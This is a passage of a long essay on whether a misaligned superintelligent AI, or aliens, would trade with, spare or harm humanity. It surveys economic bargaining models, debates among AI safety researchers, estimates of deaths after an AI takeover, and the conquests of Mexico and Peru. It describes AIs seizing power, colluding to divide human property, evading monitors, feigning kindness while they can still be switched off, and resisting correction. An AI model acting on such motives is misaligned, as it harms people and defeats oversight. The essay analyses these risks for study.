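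Giving AIs a right not to be deleted may not solve this. Suppose people grant that right but still make the AI work for them. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it would do better to revolt. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both are possible with 5,000 to share, but not with 3,999. A promise to treat the AI well is also hard to believe, because every improvement in its treatment comes at people's expense, and they could withdraw it later.

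A good contract leaves both sides better off, so both have a reason to keep it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small exchange, such as a vaccine for some computing time. In their model, each such deal gives each side 3 units of benefit and leaves both able to make another, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have got from a surprise attack.

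That arithmetic leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just increase the number of deals required, but a sufficiently impatient agent would never get there. If an agent values each deal at $\delta$ times the one before, an endless series of them is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. An agent that made one deal a year would have to be extraordinarily patient. One that made a thousand deals a year would only have to value next year's gains at about 55 per cent of this year's. The proposal therefore works much better if AIs trade constantly and with many people.

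Even then, attacking would be the best reply to an attack, because a side that kept trading would get nothing. Trade makes peace possible in this model, but peace lasts only while each side expects the other to keep it, so fear of an attack could still cause a war.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. These results are encouraging for AI that resembles a foreign country, but less relevant to AI that could replace its trading partners with machines, since none of the groups studied could do that.

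Like Goldstein's account of war, the proposal is meant for AI about as powerful as we are. Salib and Goldstein admit that the most capable systems "may simply not need anything from humans", but they hope comparative advantage will give even very intelligent AI a reason to trade with us for a long time. Their argument requires human work to stay valuable in the long run, because selling land and minerals would sustain trade only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

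### What might restrain a robber

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips, cares nothing for human welfare, and needs zinc that people own. He then removes people's advantages one at a time, without relying on courts to protect us from the strongest AI.

While governments can still punish AIs, even a misaligned AI will buy zinc rather than steal it if it expects theft to be punished. The threat of punishment is credible only if people would lose less by enforcing the law than by tolerating the theft. Suppose they would lose 8 from a theft. If they would lose only 3 from recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they would do so, and the AI therefore buys the zinc. If they would lose 12, they put up with the theft.

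Suppose next that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong AIs control other territory. People can't stop it from robbing them, but some of them can move their businesses to a rival that would take less. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". Let $S$ be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, $s$ what it gets in each later year once people have left, and $T$ what it gets every year by taking only some of their output. If it values next year's income at $\delta$ times this year's, it shows restraint when

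$$T \ge (1-\delta)\,S + \delta s$$

If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 40 and $s$ is 10, the AI takes the smaller amount as long as $\delta$ is at least two thirds, but it still pays nothing for what it takes. Rivals could also agree to treat people equally badly, and Thompson accepts that this would remove the protection.

The same formula applies when people live under a single ruler and have no rival to flee to, but $s$ is now low because people who lose everything stop producing much. A patient ruler therefore taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain how dictators behave. Thompson grants that the arrangement could amount to slavery, but argues that a patient owner would still provide food, health care and education if these raised output.

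Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it could back itself up and live indefinitely. He warns that building AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend to make it less likely to seek power, might therefore backfire. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI which expects its developer to replace it has reason to act soon, even if its plan might fail.

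Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same zinc. However patient it is, it can't gain future taxes by sparing people. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can choose to produce only what they need to live on, leaving hardly anything to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the zinc would be worth 8 to the AI when it arrived, and the AI could get 5 by ignoring people and doing something else. It would then pay as long as it valued the later delivery at no less than five eighths of an immediate one.

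Thompson's payoffs don't quite fit his claim that people fare worse with each change. People paid in advance receive the full benefit of trade, unlike the taxed subjects of a patient ruler. This is because he lets people withhold their work only in the last case, when they are paid in advance. A ruler strong enough to enslave people could presumably punish them for withholding it, so payment in advance would probably work best against an agent that can raid people but not govern them.

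Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have no way out, and the AI cares little about the future. This usefully corrects the idea that strength and bad goals are enough to cause it. But he assumes that the AI has no better use for what people have. He defends this by appealing to comparative advantage, suggesting that the AI's processing power might be better spent on interstellar engineering than on making zinc.

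Without that assumption, patience can make matters worse. Suppose the AI could replace people with machines and earn 50 a year from the same mines. In the formula, $s$ is now 50 instead of 10, so the right-hand side can never fall below 50. Taxing people brings in only 40, so however patient the AI is, it would gain more by replacing them. An impatient AI might leave them alone for longer, because the machines would take time and money to build before they earned anything.

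Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from us, and says it would have little reason to steal. It might still pollute the planet, for example, but people could pay it to stop. Paying it would require us to have something it wanted, which is unlikely if it needs nothing from us.

### When the AI can do without us

Bengio and colleagues think a deal with an AI would probably last only until the AI was able to take over. They argue that negotiation depends on a balance of power, in which neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. There are some exceptions in nature, such as a predator that would have nothing to eat if it hunted its prey to extinction. But a predator and its prey live in different ways, while companies are designing AI to do the work that people do. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer to compare AI to an invasive species, which competes with native species for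 the same resources. The AI that puts machines in the mines behaves like an invasive species, whereas Thompson's patient ruler behaves like a predator that still needs its prey.

Mohseni turns this concern into a bargaining model. He asks whether people would end up better off than before AI, which is a higher standard than avoiding a massacre. The answer depends on their leverage, meaning what they can withhold from the AI or the losses they can impose on it. It also depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. For the weaker side, that outcome can be worse than never having met the other. If a mining company could flood a farmer's land, he might willingly sign a deal that leaves him poorer than before the company arrived.

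In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share $x$, their payoff is $1 - e^{-sx}$, where $s$ now measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and $s$ is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people reach the same payoff with a tenth of them, so they gain from AI as long as their share is more than 0.1.

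The AI's independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most the fraction it would lose without them, $1 - \theta$. So exchange can leave both sides better off only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(x_h, \bar{x})$$

where $x_h$ is the share people need to match their old payoff, and $\bar{x}$ is the share that keeps human workers and institutions going. Suppose $x_h$ is 0.1 and $\bar{x}$ is smaller. An AI that could manage 80 per cent of its output alone would accept giving people anything up to 0.2, so there is room for a deal. One that could manage 95 per cent alone would offer at most 0.05, and people would be worse off than before it existed.

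This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that is twice as capable loses twice as much output without human help, but it also keeps twice as much. In this respect, a more capable AI that needs people is safer than a less capable one that doesn't.

Even an AI that depends on people might leave them much worse off. Mohseni finds that if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only enough to keep them working, or enough to match what they would get if negotiations failed, whichever is higher. Suppose a share of 0.02 is enough to keep them working, and they would lose 80 per cent of their old payoff if negotiations failed. They would then accept a deal that gives them about 0.18, compared with 0.63 before AI.

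An AI's need for humans as a species also does little for people who compete with each other. If an AI needs technicians but could hire them from any of several countries, each country has a reason to undercut the others, and the AI pays each one no more than its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. A small group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, could do very well while most people lost out. Competition between AIs would push wages up, but never above what human help is worth to the AI.

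### How much would the AI have to care?

Once the AI is fully independent ($\theta = 1$), trade gives it no reason to leave people anything. People could still keep their tenth of the resources by threatening to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output, but that threat gets harder to carry out as the output grows. Without such a threat, what people keep depends on how much the AI cares about them.

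Mohseni represents this with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The AI gives that much weight to the human payoff and the rest to its own goal. If its capability is $\kappa$, leaving people a tenth of the resources costs it $0.1\kappa$ in terms of its goal and gives people 0.63. It is willing to do this only if $0.63\alpha$ is greater than $0.1\kappa(1-\alpha)$. More generally, people can be better off than before AI only if

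$$\alpha > \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b}$$

where $b$ is their payoff before AI, 0.63. The table shows the minimum weight when human productivity stays at ten times its old level, and when it rises in step with the AI's capability.

| AI capability | Minimum weight if human productivity stays at 10 | Minimum weight if human productivity equals AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
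| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In the middle column, people always need a tenth of the resources, so the AI gives up more and more by sparing them as it finds better uses for that tenth. In the right-hand column, people need a tenth of the resources at first but only a thousandth by the end, and the amount the AI gives up stays the same. These are minimum requirements. If the AI had all the bargaining power, 0.61 would become 0.73, but it would still not rise with capability.

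The numbers depend on how we measure the AI's goal against human welfare, so 0.61 has no special meaning. The important question is whether the requirement approaches 1. Mohseni says it does if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to us. He accepts that this premise could be false. With growth, supporting people might take so few resources that moderate concern would be enough. But people need land, food and energy, and he thinks technology can reduce the amounts only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount.

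An AI that cared enough might also lose out to others that didn't. If one kind of AI leaves people 10 per cent of its resources and another keeps everything, the second grows faster. Mohseni calculates that the selfish kind spreads unless it can expect to lose at least 10 per cent of its resources to penalties. A 30 per cent penalty would be enough if monitors caught half of the selfish AIs, since the expected loss would be 15 per cent, but not if they caught only a quarter, since it would then be 7.5 per cent.

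If the monitors are AIs, selfish ones may appear among them. The expected penalty would fall from the 15 per cent starting point to below 10 per cent once a third of all the AIs were selfish, and the selfish kind would then take over. This result assumes that AIs multiply according to the resources they keep, which might not be true while developers decide which systems to copy.

It would be hard to rely on trade for protection from extraterrestrials. An old civilisation would already be fully independent of us when we met, and few goods would be worth carrying between stars. We might sell it information about our biology or our music, which is easy to send by radio, but it would have little reason to buy the same information twice. Even so, Mohseni's model doesn't imply that such a civilisation would harm us, because it might not want anything we have.

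### Will people be worth what they use?

Thompson, Mohseni, and Salib and Goldstein broadly agree about how a selfish AI would respond to incentives, but disagree about whether human output will stay worth more to it than the resources people use. Salib and Goldstein think it could, perhaps indefinitely. Thompson's argument that a patient ruler would keep taxing people depends on this. Mohseni assumes that AI will eventually do without human help, but allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

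Trade looks like good protection for people during the transition to advanced AI but poor protection afterwards. For now, AI depends on people to run its supply chain. A shortage of chips would also favour human workers for a while, because computing time would be too valuable to use on jobs that people can do. But an AI that is short of chips has a reason to build more chip factories, which need electricity, land and materials. In the long run it would probably compete with us for these resources, and comparative advantage protects us least when that happens.

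Horses are the usual example of workers who stopped being worth their upkeep. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Comparative advantage still applied to horses, because a horse could have pulled a cart and freed an engine for more valuable work. But for most jobs, the horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

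Horses were in a worse position than people in some ways. They couldn't bargain or refuse to work, their owners controlled their breeding, and they had never owned the fields that fed them. People now own almost everything. If horses had owned land, the rent could have fed them after tractors replaced them, as long as somebody enforced their claim to it.

Hanson's proposal would put people in the position of that horse. Mohseni objects that once people have no leverage, their property is only as safe as the enforcer wants it to be. If the enforcer is an AI, that safety again depends on whether the AI cares about us. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose have the same weakness if the AI comes to gain less from continuing to trade with us than from taking what we have.

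Courts protect the property of people who can't defend themselves, such as small children. But the adults who run the courts usually care about children and were once children. An AI that had never been weak, and never expected to be, would have less reason to protect the property of the weak.

In 1751, David Hume imagined creatures living among us that were rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their anger. He thought justice would not restrain how we treated them, and that they could own nothing, because property rules exist to benefit parties who need each other to keep them. He added that ordinary humanity would still oblige us to treat them gently.

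## Would an agent that needs nothing from us leave us unharmed?

An agent that needs nothing from us has no reason to trade with us, but it may have no reason to harm us either. Most people need nothing from the fish in a remote lake and have never harmed one. If a superior agent saw us the same way, premise 4 of the argument would fail even though it had no interest in trade and no kindness.

### Too unimportant to harm

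The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) argues in the discussion under his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs will have less reason to harm people as they depend on people less. In the near future, people will still control most of the physical world, so an AI that attacked them would risk retaliation. Later, when AIs do nearly all the work, people won't be able to retaliate, but they also won't be able to obstruct the AIs much.

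He compares us to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anybody else's plans. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them, but they don't, so hardly anyone has a reason to work against them. The argument from power-seeking is weakest here because we would likewise rarely interfere with a far more advanced civilisation's plans.

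The comparison with wild animals is less comforting, because people clear forests for roads and farms without having anything against the animals that live there. Barnett thinks we would do better than wild animals because we can negotiate and make agreements, and because we might enhance ourselves enough to keep up with AI. He also suggests that AIs may develop norms against harming the less capable, since today's best AI will one day be weaker than its successors. People similarly protect the elderly partly because they expect to be old themselves.

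A norm like that would give an AI a reason to protect the weak even if it had never been weak. But AIs could protect only outdated AIs, and an AI that kept upgrading itself might never expect to fall behind.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in the same discussion that norms among people work because almost everybody wants to fit in. He estimates that about 1 per cent of people don't, and the rest willingly punish them. He argues that AIs that cared only about their own goals would follow a rule only while somebody enforced it, and the enforcers might break it too. The AIs could all gain by agreeing to divide up what people own. Byrnes expects people to have less and less to bargain with, until the AIs offer them a painless death in return for not resisting, which both sides would still prefer to a fight. Barnett accepts that AIs might extort people, but he expects AI to create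 so much wealth that people could retire comfortably anyway.

### Civilisations that stay at home

The case that extraterrestrials would be indifferent to us depends on where they would want to be. In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that advanced civilisations are more likely to optimise than to expand. He contrasts an empire, which keeps adding territory, with something like a city-state, which makes increasingly efficient use of a compact region. The urge to spread may be a leftover from biological evolution, and a civilisation of digital minds might not keep it.

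Physics gives such a civilisation some reasons to stay compact. No signal travels faster than light, so a computer as wide as the Earth needs at least 0.04 seconds to send a message from one side to the other, and one as wide as the Earth's orbit needs almost 17 minutes. Parts that are too far apart can't work closely together. Heat matters too. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

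where $T$ is the computer's absolute temperature and $k$ is a constant of nature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. A civilisation that wanted to calculate as much as possible might therefore prefer cold, empty space to a warm planet like ours.

The futurist John Smart takes this further in his transcension hypothesis (2012), which proposes that civilisations build ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers until they end up in something like a black hole and disappear from the visible universe. This would explain why we see no aliens without supposing that they are hiding from killers. Other civilisations might want a star very unlike the Sun. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar exploration, describes a proposal by the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues that an advanced civilisation could turn the carbon-rich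 dust streaming from an ageing giant star into an enormous computer. The Sun won't produce such a stream for billions of years.

But an efficient agent can still want a lot of energy. If it finds a way to do twice as much with each joule, each joule becomes more useful to it. *On Eating the Sun* cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who found that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in the form of mass. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us. Aliens would have to cross interstellar space to reach it, and they probably have a star of their own. An AI built on Earth that wanted to stay in one compact region would stay in this one. So even if Ćirković is right about what advanced minds want, his argument is much more reassuring about aliens than about AI.

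We are also more likely to meet the exceptions. If 999 civilisations out of 1,000 stay at home, any that reaches us is probably the one that left. Smart thinks very few civilisations will resist the move inwards, but a single one that spread through the galaxy could meet all the others.

### Harm as a side effect

An agent that is indifferent to us can still hurt us while pursuing other goals. Mohseni agrees that an AI that could get what it wanted without taking anything of ours would leave us no worse off. But an AI could take things from us without attacking anybody, by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. If an AI paid ten times the usual price for farmland and covered it with solar panels, people who owned no land would go hungry, even if every sale were voluntary.

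AIs don't breathe or catch diseases, so they would bear few of the costs of ruining the air or releasing a germ. Their waste heat alone could be dangerous, because nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. The Earth's absolute temperature varies roughly with the fourth root of the power it has to get rid of:

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} \approx \left(1 + \frac{\text{extra power}}{\text{absorbed sunlight}}\right)^{1/4}$$

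The Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. Suppose an AI ran on nuclear fusion and used 600 times as much energy as humanity does now. That would add about a tenth to the heat the Earth has to radiate into space, and the average temperature would rise by about 7°C, from 15°C to 22°C, even if greenhouse gas levels stayed the same. An AI economy that started from humanity's present energy use and doubled it every year would reach that level in a little over nine years.

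Computers that run on sunlight would compete with plants for it. According to Centauri Dreams, Laughlin and colleagues calculate that computing already uses energy equal to about two ten-millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. If computing's demand for energy keeps growing exponentially, they expect it to need all of that sunlight in roughly a century, which implies a doubling every four and a half years. They also think computers could become more than ten million times as efficient. Greater efficiency would postpone the conflict only if the computers' owners didn't use the energy saved to compute more.

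Living things are also a source of fuel, as Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. That is a weak motive for a patient agent, which could collect the same energy from sunlight in about ten days with perfect collectors. But Soares adds that an agent with no concern for us could burn the forest and then put up the collectors, as long as the forest yielded more energy than it took to harvest.

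### The price of a little sunlight

Some people who want AI to develop as fast as possible argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need the Earth. The numbers look good for them. Imagine that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to capture all of its light, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius $R$ at a distance $d$, so the fraction of sunlight that it intercepts is

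$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{6.37 \times 10^{6}}{2 \times 1.496 \times 10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

with both distances in metres. That is about one part in 2.2 billion. For somebody who earns $50,000 a year, the same fraction of income would be about two thousandths of a cent.

Keeping people alive without the rest of nature could take even less energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take far more, because crops store only a small part of the light they receive, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

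Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. When he wrote, the French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault might spend $77 on something he wanted, but he won't send it to you just because he can afford to. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to let light reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it cared about, so it would need some reason to leave one.

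Even if sparing us took few resources, that also wouldn't give an AI a reason to choose us over everything else that takes as little. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time until he had nothing left, he could fund only about 2.2 billion of the countless things that cost $77. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the size of the solar system makes hardly any difference. An AI that cared about us could keep us alive in a much smaller one, while a larger one wouldn't protect us from an AI that didn't care.

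The AI might not want all of the sunlight, just as plenty of people stop working once they have enough money. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that solves hard problems, and he thinks training for that produces systems that don't give up or settle for little. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, since that could take the least effort.

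Yudkowsky's commercial argument is plausible for the first of these points, since a company has no use for an AI that does nothing. But a company might be very happy with an AI that works hard on its assigned tasks and doesn't try to capture the Sun's energy, just as people can be tenacious at work without wanting to own everything. For his conclusion to hold, though, only one powerful AI has to be insatiable, if none of the others would stop it.

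### The price of delay

A new AI would start on Earth, where the factories are. The quickest way to build an industry in space might be to use up the Earth first, and keeping the planet habitable would slow the AI down. The delay could matter more to it than the sunlight. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are continually passing out of reach for good, so an agent that wants as much as possible loses a little every day it waits.

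The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that sparing us would delay the AI by something "more like a month than a year". As a rough guide to the cost, suppose that everything the agent could ever reach would slip away at a steady rate over ten billion years. A month is then worth

$$\frac{1/12}{10^{10}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-12}$$

of the total, or about one part in 120 billion. Christiano puts the whole cost of sparing humanity at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

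The answer changes if the agent is impatient. An agent that values next year's gains 10 per cent less than this year's would lose almost 1 per cent of the total value by waiting a month, about a billion times as much as a patient agent would lose.

Competition has a similar effect. Suppose two AIs of equal size are racing to take over the solar system, and each doubles its industry every month. If one waits a month to protect the Earth, the other will be twice its size, and the share of their combined industry held by the one that waited will fall from a half to a third. Protecting humanity would then mean giving up a sixth of everything instead of a hundred-billionth. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Two AIs that cared slightly about people would be more dangerous to them than one, unless the two could agree to wait.

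### Would a tiny amount of care be enough?

If an agent must give up a fraction $c$ of everything it could have to spare us, it will spare us when it values our survival at more than $c$ of that total. When $c$ is small, a very weak reason to spare us could therefore be enough, though Yudkowsky is right that a small $c$ isn't itself a reason. In Mohseni's model, an AI had to care about people a great deal, largely because they needed a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. Here people only have to survive, which takes about a billionth of all resources.

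Soares argued that an AI with no concern at all for people would kill them. In a long exchange with him, Christiano mostly accepted this but found such complete indifference implausible. He argued that humanity would gladly spend more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks most minds have messy preferences, and that there are many ways for them to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created them. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, and thought Soares had given no good argument for 99 per cent.

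Soares answered that this was a different question from the one he had asked. He also thinks that making an AI care about us a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share all our values. He allows that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but says it might then build an improved version of us and let the originals die.

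Christiano argued in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, that people care a little about what weaker creatures want for themselves. He said we would like cows to get what they want, and don't just enjoy looking at them. Soares doubted this. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend it on helping fish develop into beings that understood friendship. An AI with the same attitude to us might want to improve us in ways we would hate.

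Christiano replied that most people trying to help somebody would notice if that person didn't want to be murdered. That seems right about most human helpers, but it is less clear that it applies to creatures who don't yet exist. One commenter in the discussion loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without any chickens. An AI with that outlook might treat living people decently but see no need for future generations.

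Another commenter asked why an AI that had picked up a trillionth of our kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of our pleasure in watching enemies suffer. Christiano answered that he was disputing only the claim that AI wouldn't care about us one way or the other. When sparing us takes so few resources, a tiny dislike could matter as much as a tiny fondness. On his argument, our survival is more likely than Soares suggests, but our fate depends on small details of the AI's preferences that nobody can predict.

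An AI that cared about us only weakly could also keep us alive in ways we wouldn't want, because some of them use fewer resources than leaving us as we are. It could move everybody into shelters and let the oceans boil, or scan people's brains and run them as software. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store our brains' contents to sell to aliens. Even people who kept their homes and their health would have lost the ability to change what the AI did. Mohseni shows that if people value being able to correct the AI, it has to care enough to accept correction, which requires more care than keeping them fed.

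### How many people would die?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tries to quantify these considerations. If misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, he expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He warns that the subject is very speculative.

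His calculation starts with industrial expansion. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that it would kill everybody if the AIs had no motive to prevent that. But he thinks it about 85 per cent likely that they would have at least a small one, either because they cared about people slightly or because somebody else, such as aliens they met later, might reward them for sparing us. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient or caught in a race. They might also never get round to it, as human organisations rarely get round to their very lowest priorities. Together these figures give

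$$0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$$

or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and saves most people from the expansion. He raises this to about 75 per cent, mainly because the AIs might care about people more strongly than that.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
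| The takeover itself, if the expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The middle column adds up to the 25 per cent chance of extinction, after rounding. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points, so on average he expects about half of all people to die.

A little care for us does not reduce the deaths in the bottom row. An AI that could win only by releasing a pandemic would have to give up its chance of power to spare us, which is too great a sacrifice for an AI that cares only a little. Greenblatt therefore expects a weaker AI to kill a larger fraction of people during a takeover than a stronger one would, and the most lethal attacker may be one that is barely able to win.

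The most important figure is the 85 per cent, which is a guess. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and gave a good reason to doubt that training would make an AI care about us. If developers had made an AI value actual people, their methods would have worked well, and the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. If the figure is 12 per cent instead of 85, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68 per cent to about 10. Industrial expansion would then kill most people in about nine takeovers out of ten, unless the AI cared about us strongly.

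### Do aggressive civilisations destroy themselves?

Anyone who hopes that an agent would care about us needs to explain why it would. For extraterrestrials, the best-known explanation is the astronomer Carl Sagan's. He reasoned that a civilisation with very advanced technology could easily destroy itself, so any that has lasted must have learned to live in peace. Bill Diamond similarly holds that civilisations that survive their own technology become benevolent.

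Sagan's argument is about selection, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose that half of all civilisations start out aggressive, and that 1 per cent of the aggressive ones survive the discovery of powerful weapons, compared with 50 per cent of the peaceful ones. Then only one survivor in 51 is aggressive. This is a strong effect, but about 20 of every thousand survivors would still be aggressive, and those might be the most likely to go looking for others.

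The main objection is that the test selects for peace within a civilisation, and we would be outsiders. A planet could avoid destroying itself by uniting under one government, but this might have happened through one faction conquering all the rest. Its members would also have had a reason for restraint towards each other that doesn't apply to us, because they shared a planet and could hit back. A civilisation with colonies around several stars could probably survive even a terrible war, so aggression might return without destroying it.

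A columnist in the magazine Orbiter doubts that "peaceful" and "warlike" would mean anything to aliens. Physics and chemistry are the same everywhere and may limit what alien bodies can be like, but culture depends much more on the accidents of a planet's history. The columnist has never found Sagan's argument persuasive and recommends caution about sending messages.

The argument hardly applies to AI, because an AI built by people wouldn't have survived thousands of years with dangerous technology of its own. It would get its technology from us, and we haven't had powerful weapons for very long.

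### Does moral insight grow with intelligence?

An agent that understood more might also behave better. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning leads people to extend their concern from their own families and tribes to all of humanity, and then to animals. Somebody who has to justify their conduct to others can't claim that their own interests matter more just because they are theirs. If other minds reason in the same way, sufficiently intelligent civilisations might end up with similar moral views.

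According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence need not bring greater concern for others. Human conduct only partly supports Singer's hope that it will. The societies that have learned most about what animals feel also keep billions of them in factory farms.

Better moral reasoning might also be bad for us. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one commenter expects that a mind which thought about ethics for long enough would see no reason to favour existing creatures over better ones it could create. The commenter expects to reach the same view on reflection. Such a mind would resemble the impartial civilisation that Baum and colleagues imagined, which might use our resources to support more lives than ours.

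Christiano doubts that people would give up 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had longer to think. Most people would probably agree, since they think a promise to a living person, or a living person's wish to go on living, counts for more than the happiness of somebody who might exist instead. But that view would protect us only if a superior agent shared it. Moral convergence would be reassuring only if we also knew which values minds converge on.

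### Would AI learn kindness from us?

AI could come to care about people more directly, through the human-like motives that Amodei says it picks up from text. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming any it found. This respect would be enough to keep us alive, even if the AI didn't love us.

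Yudkowsky thinks human kindness arose from accidents that a machine wouldn't share. Christiano's summary of this view in the later discussion lists about ten, including our need to trade favours, our habit of using empathy to predict what others will do, and our history of living among allies. Christiano finds this unconvincing, and a long list of causes does make kindness look less like a fluke, because another kind of mind could lack several of them and still have the rest, or have different ones of its own.

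But some of the causes on the list depend on having equals. *Niceness is unnatural* points out that people can often tell who really cares about them and who only wants a deal, and that those who don't care do less well as a result. Sincere kindness helps an agent in a society like that, but it would help much less if the agent could fake it perfectly or had nobody left to impress. An AI might copy the kindness in our writing without having needed it, and then keep it only as long as nothing in its later training worked against it.

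Human writing also contains much cruelty and many excuses for mistreating the weak. Developers can try to train an AI to keep the kindness and drop the rest, which nobody can do with extraterrestrials. But they have to judge the result by how the AI behaves while people can still switch it off, when a selfish AI would also have good reason to be kind.

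## What happened when human societies of unequal technology met?

Nobody has seen an alien civilisation or a superintelligent AI decide how to treat people, so human history is the closest evidence we have. Hawking's comparison with Columbus is the best-known use of it. The stronger societies had better ships, weapons, organisation or immunity to disease, but no computers, so we can learn more from them about motive and restraint than about what computing power can do.

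### Mexico and Peru

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants and took tribute from several million people. Cortés entered the city as a guest and seized its ruler, Moctezuma, but lost hundreds of men when the inhabitants drove him out in the summer of 1520. Smallpox then killed many of the city's defenders, including Moctezuma's successor. Cortés came back with tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 after a siege of about three months.

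Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, in November 1532. An epidemic, possibly of smallpox, had killed Atahualpa's father a few years earlier, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother. He left his army camped nearby and came to the meeting with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them, captured Atahualpa, collected a roomful of gold as ransom and then executed him. They took the Inca capital a year later, although an Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

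The historian Matthew Restall (2003), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, credits the Spanish victories mainly to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel swords. He thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Guns and horses mattered less, because the Spaniards had few of either. Spaniards had already made a habit of seizing rulers in the Caribbean, so the tactic showed no special genius.

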